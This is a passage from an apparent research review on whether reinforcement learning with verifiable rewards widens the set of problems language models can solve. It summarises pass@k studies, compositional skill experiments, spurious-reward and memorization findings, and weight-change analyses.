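In the first 150 steps, pass@1 on the test problems more than doubled and coverage barely changed. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 rose by only 3 more points while coverage fell by over 4. Most of the later improvement was on the training problems, so some of the lost coverage may come from training on the same 2,000 problems too many times. The researchers also compared six algorithms, including PPO and GRPO. Pass@256 on the test problems ended between 67.0% and 69.7%, and all six slightly beat the base model on MATH500, so coverage in this comparison was roughly unchanged rather than smaller.

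A base model might get its extra solutions by luck, so the researchers read the reasoning traces behind them. On GSM8K, they checked the problems that each model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had written at least one sound trace for 24 of its 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. On AIME 2024, they first removed problems whose answers a model could guess without working them out. The base model had sound traces for 5 of its 6 hardest solved problems, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for 4 of 6. The base model's rare solutions are evidently not all guesses, though the AIME numbers are very small.

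Another test asked whether the trained model's traces were ones the base model might have written. It used perplexity, which for an answer of T tokens is

PPL = exp( −(1/T) Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) )

A perplexity of 1.5 means that the model gave the tokens a typical probability of 1/1.5, or about 67%. The researchers had Qwen2.5-7B and its trained version each write 16 answers to two AIME problems. The trained model's answers had perplexities under the base model in the lower part of the range for the base model's own answers, so the base model was quite likely to produce such text. Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained model's reasoning paths were already in the base model's distribution. Two problems are weak evidence for this, and an average over a thousand tokens can hide a single improbable step that the whole solution depends on.

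A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 stayed well above its base model along the whole pass@k curve, while the RLVR version did not. One would expect this from training on a stronger model's traces.

### Problems gained and problems lost

Two models can have the same coverage score but solve different problems. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) therefore counted the problems that only the trained model solved (gains) and those that only the starting model solved (losses). They used up to 8,192 attempts per problem in mathematics and up to 2,048 in other areas.

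| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost | Net change, share of all problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | −3.7% |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | −0.8% |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | −1.8% |
| Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | −0.5% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | −0.2% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | −1.4% |

Losses exceed gains in every row. Chance alone would produce some of both, because a problem that a model solves once in several thousand attempts may be solved in one run and not the next. But chance should produce about as many gains as losses, so only the surplus of losses is evidence of an effect from training, and for most of these models it is below 2% of the problems. All but the OLMo model started from models that already wrote long reasoning traces, most of them distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The table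 therefore mostly shows the effect of further RLVR on a reasoning model rather than the effect of RLVR on a base model.

Wu and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect few gains. RLVR learns only from answers that the model samples, so it can never reinforce a correct answer with a probability of zero. Because a language model gives every sequence of tokens some probability above zero, the practical version of the argument sets a threshold, such as 1 in 10,000. Training will almost never sample correct answers below that threshold, so it will almost never reward them.

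This explains why gains are rare, but not why there are losses. In fact an appendix proves that an idealised form of RLVR would cause none. Suppose that training did nothing except multiply the probability of every correct answer by the same factor e^β and then rescale the total to 1. A problem with success rate c would end up with a success rate of

e^β c / (1 − c + e^β c)

This is never lower than c. For example, with a factor of 9, a success rate of 0.10 becomes 0.50 and one of 0.02 becomes about 0.16. Under this ideal, pass@k could not fall for any problem at any k, so the losses must come from ways real training differs from it.

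Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, points to two such differences. Real training samples only a few answers to each problem, so rarely solved problems usually provide no learning signal. Updates from easier problems also change the same parameters, so the model can lose a rare solution before training has rewarded it. On this account, the losses should occur mostly on problems that the base model solves occasionally.

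To test the idea, Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B on Omni-MATH with a small change to GRPO. The frozen base model first makes eight attempts at each problem. Training proceeds as usual unless all eight fail, in which case the problem contributes only a penalty for moving away from the base model. Across three training runs, this method gave higher pass@1 and higher coverage than ordinary GRPO, which did lose problems of the predicted kind. Some of the coverage loss is therefore avoidable, at least in this model, though the method only preserves existing solutions without searching for new ones.

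*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, October 2026), a theoretical paper, argues that the trade-off is unavoidable under certain conditions. It treats a model as a mixture of solution strategies shared across problems, in which training shifts probability towards the strategies that succeed most often on average. Strengthening one strategy must weaken another, so if each strategy is the only way to solve some problem, every rise in pass@1 lowers the success rate on at least one problem. If the hardest problems depend only on strategies with below-average success, their success rates fall too, and the base model must eventually overtake the trained one as k grows.

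The proof rests on assumptions that real models may not meet. Many of a base model's attempts use approaches that solve nothing, and training can take probability from those without harming any problem. Liu also proves that the trade-off disappears when one strategy is at least as good as all the others on every problem. More importantly, the proof assumes that training can neither add strategies nor improve existing ones. The paper's conclusion that reinforcement learning cannot widen what a model can solve follows directly from that assumption.

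### Do the base model's extra solutions count?

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Random guessing would produce the right answer to a given problem at least once in 256 attempts 23% of the time, and at least once in 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. Models don't guess uniformly, but a correct final answer is weaker evidence that a model can solve the problem as the number of attempts grows.

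Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K. It uses the same estimator as pass@k, but counts an attempt as correct only if both its answer and its reasoning are correct. They applied it to Qwen2.5-32B and its DAPO-trained version. There were too many traces to read by hand, so an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 judged each one several times, and the researchers checked some of the hardest cases themselves.

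The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as it had in Yue and colleagues' study, but the trained model kept a clear lead on CoT-Pass@K for AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, up to 1,024 attempts. The AIME 2025 result is more convincing because that exam came out after the base model's training data ended, so the model could not have memorised the solutions. The two models differed little on MATH500 and AMC 2023 because the base model soon found sound solutions to most problems. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues suggest this is because the DAPO training used problems with whole-number answers, while Minerva has many physics questions and less regular answers.

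They also give a reason why a reward for correct answers should improve the reasoning. Suppose that sound reasoning reaches the right answer with probability α and unsound reasoning with a lower probability β. If a share p of the model's traces is sound, the average advantage of a sound trace in a large GRPO group is

(1 − p)(α − β) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. This is positive whenever α is greater than β, and the corresponding figure for an unsound trace, −p(α − β)/σ, is negative. With α = 0.9, β = 0.1 and p = 0.3, a sound trace gets about +1.18 and an unsound one about −0.51. On average, training therefore favours sound reasoning even though the verifier never looks at it. The argument needs some sound traces to start with, however. It explains how they become more common on problems where the model already produces them, and does not show that they will appear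 where there were none.

The effect is also slow. When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, the share of correct answers with sound reasoning rose from the first steps. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but many of those answers still relied on flawed reasoning.

The AIME result is a serious objection to taking the base model's lead at face value, but it comes from one pair of models and depends on the judge. The base model writes much shorter answers, and a judge trained on long, explicit traces may mark a terse solution as incomplete even if its steps are right. Lucky guesses also can't explain all the crossing curves, because Yue and colleagues saw the curves cross in programming too, where it is nearly impossible to pass a full set of unit tests by guessing.

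### Longer training and outside help

Another reply is that the early experiments were too short and too narrow. ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), a 2025 project, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 for much longer and on a wider mixture of tasks, including mathematics, code and puzzles from Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated reasoning tasks. According to Wen and colleagues, ProRL's developers argued that other researchers had trained on a single subject and stopped before the model could really explore.

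Wu and colleagues retested ProRL on some of these puzzles and found very different patterns. Each cell gives the score of the starting model, then that of ProRL:

| Puzzle | pass@1 | pass@256 | Largest budget tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dice probabilities | 0% / 18% | 36% / 100% | 100% / 100% (8,192 attempts) |
| Colouring a 20-point graph | 0% / 88% | 29% / 100% | 90% / 100% (4,096 attempts) |
| Boxnet (planning) | 2% / 10% | 21% / 33% | 35% / 49% (16,384 attempts) |
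| Family relationships | 14% / 84% | 90% / 86% | 100% / 88% (1,024 attempts) |
| Counting animals' legs | 4% / 28% | 32% / 30% | 40% / 30% (1,024 attempts) |

The starting model eventually solves all the dice puzzles, though at 256 attempts nearly two-thirds of them appear solvable only by ProRL. The gap also narrows greatly on graph colouring with more attempts. On Boxnet it is still 15 points after 16,384 attempts, which is the best evidence here for a real gain in coverage. On the last two puzzles, ProRL's curve is nearly flat, and the starting model overtakes it.

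Wu and colleagues suggest two explanations for the gains. The starting model may be able to do each part of a task but rarely get all the parts right in one answer, and training may teach it to put them together. Or ProRL may be better at giving answers in the form the checker accepts, because it trained on these puzzles. The researchers rewrote the format instructions and cleaned up the answers before scoring to reduce that advantage, but they can't rule it out. Across the standard benchmarks in the earlier table, ProRL had by far the largest net loss. Long training seems to have made more problems solvable on some of the tasks the model trained on, but fewer elsewhere.

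In June 2026 Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, reported a broad increase in coverage. They worked with five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and put each one through three rounds of training. Each round has three steps:

1. The model makes 256 attempts at every training problem, which sorts the problems by how many attempts it needs.
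2. A teacher model writes solutions to between 20 and 43 problems that the model solves very rarely or not at all, and the model learns to imitate them.
3. GRPO then trains the model on a range of problems chosen to include hard ones along with enough that it can sometimes solve.

Curriculum training raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models, averaged across AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. There were 538 cases in which a starting model failed all 256 attempts at a test problem, and the curriculum-trained models solved 226 of them. The number of unsolved cases fell to 350, which implies that the trained models also failed in 38 cases that the starting models had solved.

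Because the study also used a teacher's solutions, it is weak evidence about what RLVR does on its own. Each round used only a few dozen examples, far fewer than ordinary distillation, but they targeted exactly the problems from which RLVR gets no signal. The study reports no model trained on the teacher's solutions alone, so it cannot show how much the reinforcement learning added.

Some of the baselines also look too low. Qwen3-8B scores 0% on AIME 2024 with one attempt and 23.3% with 256. In the same study, the older Qwen2.5-7B reaches 40% with 256 attempts, while the distilled 8-billion-parameter model that Wen and colleagues used to judge AIME solutions reaches 16.7%. The starting models may have reached the output limit or failed to format their answers correctly, in which case part of the gain comes from learning to finish an answer. The paper also reports two different pass@1 scores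 for the curriculum-trained Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, 63.9% in one table and 46.1% in another. Still, the study makes it plausible that a small amount of outside help lets a model learn, through reinforcement learning, to solve problems it would otherwise never solve.

### What a pass@k curve can settle

Sampling temperature, like the sampling budget, affects these comparisons. RLVR makes a model's answers more alike, so at the same temperature a trained model explores less than its base model. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its output was about as varied as the base model's. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly but remained lower, so reduced variety accounts for only part of the difference. Raising both models' temperatures would not have been a fair comparison either, because the base model's answers start to lose coherence above 1.0.

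It is very uncertain whether these results apply to the strongest systems of late 2026. The largest model in any of these comparisons has 32 billion parameters, and the longest GRPO run in the table from Yue and colleagues lasted 450 steps. DeepSeek trained the far larger R1-Zero for more than 20 times as many steps. A larger base model may have more partial skills for training to combine, but it also has more coverage to lose. Developers also combine RLVR with distillation, which can widen coverage, so a finished reasoning model may solve problems that its base model cannot, even if RLVR made none of them solvable. Outsiders can't check this without access to the base models.

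For small open-weight models, the evidence indicates that ordinary RLVR greatly increases the chance of success on problems the model could already solve sometimes. The model becomes able to solve few new problems, and often loses the ability to solve slightly more than it gains. Coverage does increase in some cases, most clearly on tasks where the starting model is very weak or where a teacher helps.

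The lost coverage matters more when someone can recognise a correct answer. A programmer with a good set of unit tests can generate 1,000 candidate programs and keep one that passes, so a base model may be the better choice. Most users have no such checker and read a single answer. On the family-relationship puzzles, someone who asks once is far better off with ProRL, which gave the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 14% for the starting model. However, the starting model solved every problem within 1,024 attempts, while ProRL never solved about one in eight.

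## Controlled training experiments and theory: when are new skills learned?

A model that fails a problem 256 times may lack one of the skills the problem requires, or it may have them all but rarely use them together. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart by sampling repeatedly on a public benchmark, because they seldom know what was in the model's pretraining data or exactly which skills each problem requires. Researchers have therefore built artificial tasks in which they control both. They teach or measure the parts of a task, train the model with rewards, and then test it on combinations they kept out of training.

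### What the experiments control

In these studies, a skill is a small operation that the researchers can name, such as dividing one number by another or recalling someone's business partner. Composition means using several skills in one solution.

Public benchmarks make it hard to tell whether a model has learned a new skill. If the pretraining text contained the test problems, a remembered answer looks like reasoning. Benchmarks also mix topics and difficulties, as *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) points out, so the few problems that a model never solves are hidden in an average dominated by easier ones. Harder problems also tend to be longer, so a model that has only learned to keep going can seem to have learned a new way of combining skills.

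These experiments never fully control what a model has learned beforehand. Nearly all of them start from pretrained models that know some arithmetic, English and programming, so researchers can withhold a combination from the reward training but not from the pretraining. Some researchers get around this by inventing people or programming languages that no model can have read about.

### Withheld patterns in Countdown

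In the number game Countdown, a player combines a few given numbers, using each once, to reach a target with any of the four arithmetic operations. Given 4, 3, 2 and 2 and a target of 16, one solution is 2 × 2 × 3 + 4. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, replaced the numbers in each solution with letters, so this one becomes the pattern A × B × C + D. They treated patterns that differ only in order, such as (A + B) + C and C + (A + B), as the same. They could then withhold a pattern from training while keeping the number of steps fixed.

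Park and colleagues also changed how the puzzles were made. They chose the pattern first and then found numbers to fit it. The usual method builds expressions at random and can produce A + B + C + D in 120 ways but A/(B − C/D) in only one, so easy patterns dominate.

Researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on puzzles with three or four numbers. The models then solved 68–75% of five-number puzzles and 41–45% of six-number puzzles within 32 attempts, although they had not trained on puzzles of either length.

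To test composition, the researchers removed A/B + C and the four-number patterns built on it, such as A/(B + C) + D, from the training puzzles. The 1.5-billion-parameter model still learned to solve puzzles with these patterns, first the three-number pattern and then the longer ones. The base model could already write expressions of these shapes, but it very rarely did so on the puzzles that needed them, even with 512 times the training budget. So the model mostly learned when to use a pattern.

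Some combinations were harder than others of the same length. Among four-number patterns with division as the main operation, the 1.5-billion-parameter model was right 88% of the time when it used a balanced pattern, with two numbers on each side. This fell to 77% when the three-number part came before the division sign and 61% when it came after. To write A/(B − C/D), a model has to write the division sign before it has worked out what to divide by. The 7-billion-parameter model had a smaller gap, with 83% when the three-number part came first and 80% when it came second. With subtraction as the main operation, it did slightly better when the three-number part came second. Planning ahead is plausibly hard for a model that writes from left to right, but the difficulty seems to shrink as models get larger.

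### Separate skills first, combined tasks afterwards

Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, controlled what the model knew by using biographies of invented people. The biographies used 39 relations, such as spouse, boss and business partner. Combined questions required the model to recall some facts from training and read others in the prompt. For example, to name the occupation of the business partner of a company's new chief editor, the model read who the editor was, then recalled the editor's business partner and that partner's occupation. Questions chained two to five relations.

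The researchers tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on combined questions of increasing novelty: relation chains that had appeared in training, new chains made only of relations from training, and chains with at least one relation that had appeared in no training question.

| Training | Familiar chains | New chains | Withheld relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation on separate skills | 35.2% | 28.2% | 24.1% |
| Imitation on combined questions | 90.3% | 76.3% | 18.4% |
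| Imitation on combined questions, then RLVR on combined questions | 80.3% | 67.5% | 31.5% |
| Imitation on separate skills, then RLVR on combined questions | 83.1% | 66.3% | 48.8% |

The last two rows are averages over three training runs, and they divide the combined questions between imitation and RLVR, so they do not simply continue the rows above. Imitating combined questions worked very well on familiar chains but badly on withheld relations. (An appendix gives 7.8% instead of 18.4% for what appears to be the same test, but both are low.) Teaching the skills separately and then rewarding correct combined answers did much better on withheld relations. It gave no advantage on new chains of familiar relations, because the small difference between the last two rows there is within the variation between runs.

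The same RLVR produced far less improvement when the researchers had first taught the model only one of the two skills, recall or reading from the prompt. They also repeated the pass@k test with up to 512 attempts. When the model had learned both skills separately before RLVR, the trained version stayed clearly ahead of its starting point throughout. If it had instead started from training on combined questions, its lead was gone by 32 attempts, as in many public benchmark results where the pass@k curves cross.

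Cheng and colleagues conclude that RLVR is uniquely suited to combining skills, but one of their controls weakens this claim. Imitation training on a mixture of separate and combined questions reached 43.3% on withheld relations, compared with 50.9% for the matching RLVR recipe, and did slightly better on the other two tests. The choice of examples therefore explains much of the effect. A replication with Llama-3.2-1B confirmed the RLVR recipe's advantage on withheld relations (36.9% against 17.1%), but the recipe scored 9 to 13 points lower on the easier tests.

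Separate skills are a good foundation, but RLVR on them alone is not enough. In the same study, it left accuracy on combined questions at about 28% on all three tests. He, Li and colleagues found the same in a different setting in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (September 2026). They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to update data structures, which are ways of organising information in a computer, such as arrays and search trees. One copy was trained on single operations, such as inserting a number into a list, and another on whole sequences of operations, with a reward only for the final state. The first copy improved at single operations but gained little on sequences, while the second improved at both. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed the same pattern.

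The gap was widest on a task that splits a list into parts, processes them separately and merges the results. The models were nearly perfect at each operation, but the accuracy of the copy trained on single operations fell to almost zero on the whole task as the lists got longer.

He and colleagues explain the asymmetry with a bound. If ε is the model's error rate on single operations, then the chance that it fails a task of T operations is at most

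C × ε

where C measures how well the single-operation training covered the situations that arise in the longer task. If it covered them in exactly the right proportions, C equals T, so an error rate of 1% allows up to 20% failures over 20 operations. If some situations in the longer task were rare in training, C is larger, and if they never occurred, the bound gives no guarantee at all. In the other direction the argument is simpler. A model that gets whole sequences right must usually get the first operation right, so success on sequences limits errors on single operations.

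### Unseen combinations and unseen skills

Sun and colleagues found that training on single skills did improve performance on tasks that combined them. They asked Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write programs that simulate a ball bouncing inside a polygon and report the ball's position at a given time. They trained the model on six kinds of problem separately, including rotating containers, moving containers and gravity, with 1,000 examples of each. After 300 training steps, it solved 60–70% of problems in combinations it had not trained on, such as a moving container with gravity, up from almost none before training.

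These results probably differ from the data-structure results because of the kind of task. A programmer can often combine two features by joining two pieces of code, and the computer then runs every step. In the data-structure tasks, the model has to perform each operation itself, and one mistake makes everything after it wrong.

The bouncing-ball results also show the limits of transfer. As the same kinds of problems got harder, the share solved fell from 70–85% at the training difficulty to single digits at the hardest level. It stayed near zero on problems with qualitatively different motion, such as those where the ball starts from a special position and repeats the same path forever. To solve these, the model must notice a new regularity, which it can't do by combining familiar pieces of code.

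He and colleagues found a similar limit. They trained a model to build ordinary search trees and then tested it on trees that sort points in two dimensions, which require splitting the points along a different dimension at each level. They also tested it on familiar tasks put into everyday language, for example as patients booking appointments. The training produced modest gains in both cases. Training directly on the two-dimensional tasks helped much more, so the model could learn the missing skill but had not picked it up from related tasks. The training lasted only 30 steps, and a longer run might lead to more transfer.

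### Starting from almost no successes

Under GRPO, a problem that the model never solves produces no learning signal. Sun and colleagues tested whether a different reward could provide one. They used puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 online game in which players build machines to sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a small programming language for these puzzles, so no model could have seen solutions in that form. In one family of puzzles, the program must accept any tape that contains a given sequence of colours.

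Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed all 12,800 attempts at the test puzzles (128 at each of 100 puzzles), so its average success rate was probably no higher than about 0.02%. Training with ordinary GRPO, which rewarded only programs that passed every test, produced no improvement. The researchers then rewarded each program for the share of tests it passed. The model improved at first but stalled after about 100 steps, when it still wrote almost no fully correct programs. When they switched back to the all-or-nothing reward at that point, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps and then rose quickly to nearly 100%.

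Sun and colleagues call this jump grokking, a term for sudden success after a long period without visible progress. The discovery may have been more gradual than it looks on the curve. Each step used 48 problems with 16 attempts at each, so 450 steps involved about 346,000 attempts. Even a success rate of 1 in 10,000 would have produced about 35 correct programs to learn from.

Practice on related puzzles could replace the partial credit, but only if the puzzles had the right structure. Training on another pattern-matching family prepared the model for the target puzzles, while training on an equally difficult family about comparing numbers did not. On a harder family, partial credit never led to a fully correct program.

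In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (August 2026), Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues varied the starting probability directly. They rewarded models only for exactly reproducing a misspelt film quotation. Qwen2-7B produced it 3.5% of the time before this training and 99.9% afterwards. Qwen3-1.7B rose from 0.5% to 10%, while Qwen2-1.5B rose from 0.3% to only 0.7%. Qwen3-8B never produced the quotation at the start and did not learn to. When the researchers first taught it the quotation, raising its rate to 43%, the same training raised the rate to 100%. Model size evidently mattered less than whether the model ever produced the quotation by chance.

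They ran a similar experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on one problem from AIME 2025, which asks how many pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. They trained one version of the model to make the correct answer more likely and another to suppress it. One reward depended only on the final answer, while for the other a language model gave partial credit for five steps on the way to the solution.

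| Starting model | Before RLVR | After reward for final answer | After reward with partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taught the answer | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| Unmodified | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Answer suppressed | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Partial credit greatly improved the unmodified model's performance. Clay and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can teach behaviour with almost no support in the base model, and that its apparent limits come from rewards that are too sparse. Their table supports a narrower claim. The unmodified model already solved the problem about once in 25 attempts before training, and the model that started at zero never solved it, although it learned to earn more than half of the partial credit. The researchers also trained and tested on a single problem, with a reward written by someone who knew its solution, which nobody can do for the thousands of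 problems used in ordinary training.

### When rewards for final answers can teach the steps

In *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026) worked out when a reward for the final answer should be enough for a model to learn compositional reasoning. In their simplified model, a language model has a fixed set of skills, each of which takes the text so far and produces the next token. A solution is a sequence of S choices among these skills. Training changes how likely the model is to choose each skill at each step but does not change the skills themselves.

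The theory also assumes that the correct sequence always passes the verifier, though other sequences may sometimes pass. It further assumes that different skills never produce the same token from the same text, that changing a choice at one step does not affect the choices at other steps, and that training uses only answers that pass.

Everything then depends on what the researchers call the task-advantage ratio. For a given skill at a given step, it is

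ρ = P(pass | the model chooses the skill) / P(pass | it chooses another)

The average change that training makes to the skill's score is proportional to

P(skill | pass) × (1 − P(skill)) × (1 − 1/ρ)

This simplifies to P(skill | pass) − P(skill), so training favours a skill if it is more common in correct answers than in answers generally. Suppose a model chooses a skill half the time and passes 60% of the time with it and 20% without it, a ratio of 3. The skill appears in 75% of correct answers but 50% of all answers, so training makes it more likely.

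Training succeeds if, at every step, the right skill has a ratio of at least 1 + α, for some positive α, and every wrong skill has a ratio below 1. This must hold for the starting model and for any model at least as likely as the starting model to choose the right skill at each step. Training then reaches any desired accuracy, with high probability, in a number of updates that grows roughly with S².

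The idea behind the proof is that each update makes the right skills more likely, which keeps the model within the set for which the condition holds, so the next update makes them more likely again. Updates get smaller as a skill's probability approaches 1, and longer sequences need each step to be more reliable, so training takes longer as S grows. It also takes longer when α is small or when the model rarely chooses the right skills at the start.

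Whether the condition holds depends on how much a partly correct solution helps. Suppose each wrong step halves the chance of a correct final answer. Then the right choice at any step makes a correct answer twice as likely as the wrong choice would, however long the solution is. Many ordinary problems are somewhat like this, because a model can often recover from a mistake.

Parity problems are the opposite case. The input is a string of d values, each 1 or −1, and the model has to multiply a hidden subset of them, deciding at each position whether to include the value. If any decision is wrong, the final answer is right half the time, just as if all the decisions were wrong. A correct decision therefore helps only when all the others are correct too. For a model that starts by choosing at random, α is 1/2^(d−1), or about 1 in 524,000 for 20 values. Learning is possible in principle but takes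 exponentially long.

Training can also settle on the wrong method. Barzilai and colleagues give an example in which the prompt is 1 or 2, with equal probability, and the model writes two more digits. Writing 1 twice always passes, writing 2 twice passes only when the prompt is 1, and mixed answers never pass. Suppose the model initially writes 1 with probability p at each step. If it starts with 1, it passes with probability p. If it starts with 2, it passes with probability (1 − p)/2, because it must write 2 again and the prompt must be 1. Starting with 1 is therefore better only if p is above 1/3. Training leads to 100% success if p begins above 1/3, but if p begins below 1/3, it strengthens the worse method, writing 2 twice, until the model is right half the time and stays there.

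This theory is more optimistic than Liu's, which treated whole solution strategies as fixed and so ruled out new ones by assumption. This theory fixes only the individual steps, so training can combine them into a sequence that the model would almost never have produced before. Neither theory lets training create a new step. This theory also assumes that steps don't interfere with one another, which is generous because real models use the same parameters for all of them.

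### Random rewards and remembered benchmarks

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) reports an exception to the assumption behind all this, that training works because the reward identifies correct answers. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH500 by about 21 points, compared with about 24 points for rewarding wrong answers and about 29 for rewarding correct ones. Models from other families, including OLMo2 and Llama, gained little or got worse.

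Random rewards carry no information about which answers are good, so under GRPO the average advantage of every answer is zero. Something else in the training must have improved the model. Shao and colleagues pointed to clipping, which can favour answers to which the model already assigns high probability. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes a short program while solving a mathematics problem, and it tends to be more accurate when it does. Training with random rewards made it do this more often.

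*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) proposed that memorization explains part of the gain. When given the first 60% of each MATH500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed more than half of the questions word for word, which suggests that they were in its pretraining data. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which the model could not have seen, only correct rewards produced steady improvement. The two explanations are compatible, because training that strengthens a model's most likely answers would strengthen remembered answers as well as useful habits.

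Clay and colleagues tested how the choice of prompts affects training with random rewards. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on mathematics tests after training on 100 mathematics prompts, but after training on 10,000 varied prompts from chatbot users, it barely improved on one test and got worse on another. Training OLMo 3 on 100 mathematics prompts cut its accuracy on GSM8K from 86% to about 32%, while its scores on general knowledge and instruction-following fell by only 2 or 3 points. When OLMo 3 was trained on varied prompts, all its scores eventually collapsed.

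Their explanation is that repeated training on a narrow set of prompts pushes a model towards what it already tends to do, which helps Qwen at mathematics and hurts OLMo. The narrow and broad sets differ in size as well as subject, so the experiment can't show which matters more. Either way, many RLVR studies rely on Qwen models and old mathematics benchmarks, and a higher score in that setting is weak evidence that the model has learned something new. Using invented biographies and programming languages largely avoids the problem of remembered answers, and testing a second model family helps show whether a result depends on what one family already tends to do.

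### Old skills on different tasks

Artificial tasks are limited because they involve only a few clearly defined skills. In *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern in agents that do practical computing work by typing commands. They trained Qwen3-8B by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, and tested it on 589 benchmark tasks before and after the second stage. Another language model, GPT-5.4, identified which of 60 skills, such as searching files or installing software, appeared in each attempt.

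Skills that were rare before reinforcement learning remained rare afterwards. Skills that tended to appear together also continued to do so, with a correlation of 0.83 between the patterns before and after training. But the correlation was only 0.27 for which tasks the agent solved with similar sets of skills. After training, the agent was evidently using much the same skills, but for different tasks than before.

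Some of that change may be chance, since an agent rarely does a task exactly the same way twice. Averages over 589 tasks will also vary less than lists of the few skills used in one task. This analysis would miss any skill that became more reliable without appearing more often.

A training experiment in the same study gives stronger evidence. The researchers gave two copies of the model about 13,600 examples each to imitate, one set covering a narrow range of skills and the other a wide range. The copies scored about the same after imitation, but after identical reinforcement learning, the copy trained on the wider range was well ahead. Like the biography experiment, this indicates that what a model can learn from reinforcement learning depends on the skills it already has, even when starting scores don't show the difference.

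The agent's general habits, such as checking its work or repeating failed commands, predicted success better than the skills it used, and the link grew stronger after reinforcement learning. Yao and colleagues tested whether two of these habits caused success. Penalising repetition improved overall performance. Rewarding the agent for checking its work made it check more often but did not improve overall performance.

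### How far "amplifies" and "creates" conflict

People who say that RLVR amplifies existing abilities and people who say that it creates new ones are often describing the same result, but the first group is counting skills and the second is counting solved problems. In the Countdown experiment, training amplified a pattern that the base model could already write, and the model became able to solve puzzles that need the pattern, which it had barely been able to do before.

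The claims do conflict when they predict different results for the same model on the same task. If training only amplifies existing skills, the starting model should catch up with the trained one given enough attempts. The biography experiment applied the same reward training to two starting models. One caught up with its trained version by 32 attempts, and the other was still behind at 512. But 512 attempts may be too few to show that the second model would never catch up, since the starting model on ProRL's dice puzzles was far behind at 256 attempts and caught up later.

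None of these experiments shows a model learning, from rewards for final answers alone, a task at which its success rate was effectively zero. The models that succeeded after starting near zero had partial credit or practice on closely related problems. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether these aids count as part of reinforcement learning. If they do, reinforcement learning can sometimes take a model well beyond what it could do before. The case that it amplifies existing abilities rather than adding new ones is much stronger if the term covers only right-or-wrong rewards on a fixed set of problems.

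Nearly all the models in these experiments have 8 billion parameters or fewer. The strongest systems of late 2026 probably have far more skills when they begin reinforcement learning, and the theory suggests that this should let them learn many more combinations of them. Outsiders can't test this without access to the base models.

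## Studies of weights and activations: what changes inside the model

In training experiments, researchers infer what a model has learned from the problems it solves. With open-weight models, they can also compare the weights and activations before and after training. Several such studies suggest that reinforcement learning changes surprisingly little inside a model and mostly teaches it when to use abilities it already has.

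### Weights, activations and the tools for reading them

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while the model runs. Activations are the numbers the model computes from a particular text. For each token, the model keeps a list of hundreds or thousands of activations, and every layer takes this list as input and adds to its values. Researchers treat the list as a vector, meaning a point or direction in a space with that many dimensions.

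A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations while it writes. If adding the vector makes the model check its work more often, for example, the vector has a causal effect on checking.

A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that describes each activation vector with a few entries from a learned dictionary. For an activation vector x, a common version computes

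z = TopK( W_enc(x − b_enc) )

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts W_enc, W_dec, b_enc and b_dec to make the reconstruction x̂ as close as possible to x. Each dictionary entry is called a feature. To interpret a feature, researchers collect the text examples that activate it most strongly and ask a person or another language model to describe what they have in common.

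### How many weights change

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared public models before and after training. They counted a weight as unchanged if it differed by no more than 0.00001. Reinforcement learning left 68.5–96% of the weights unchanged, while ordinary imitation training left only 6–15% unchanged.

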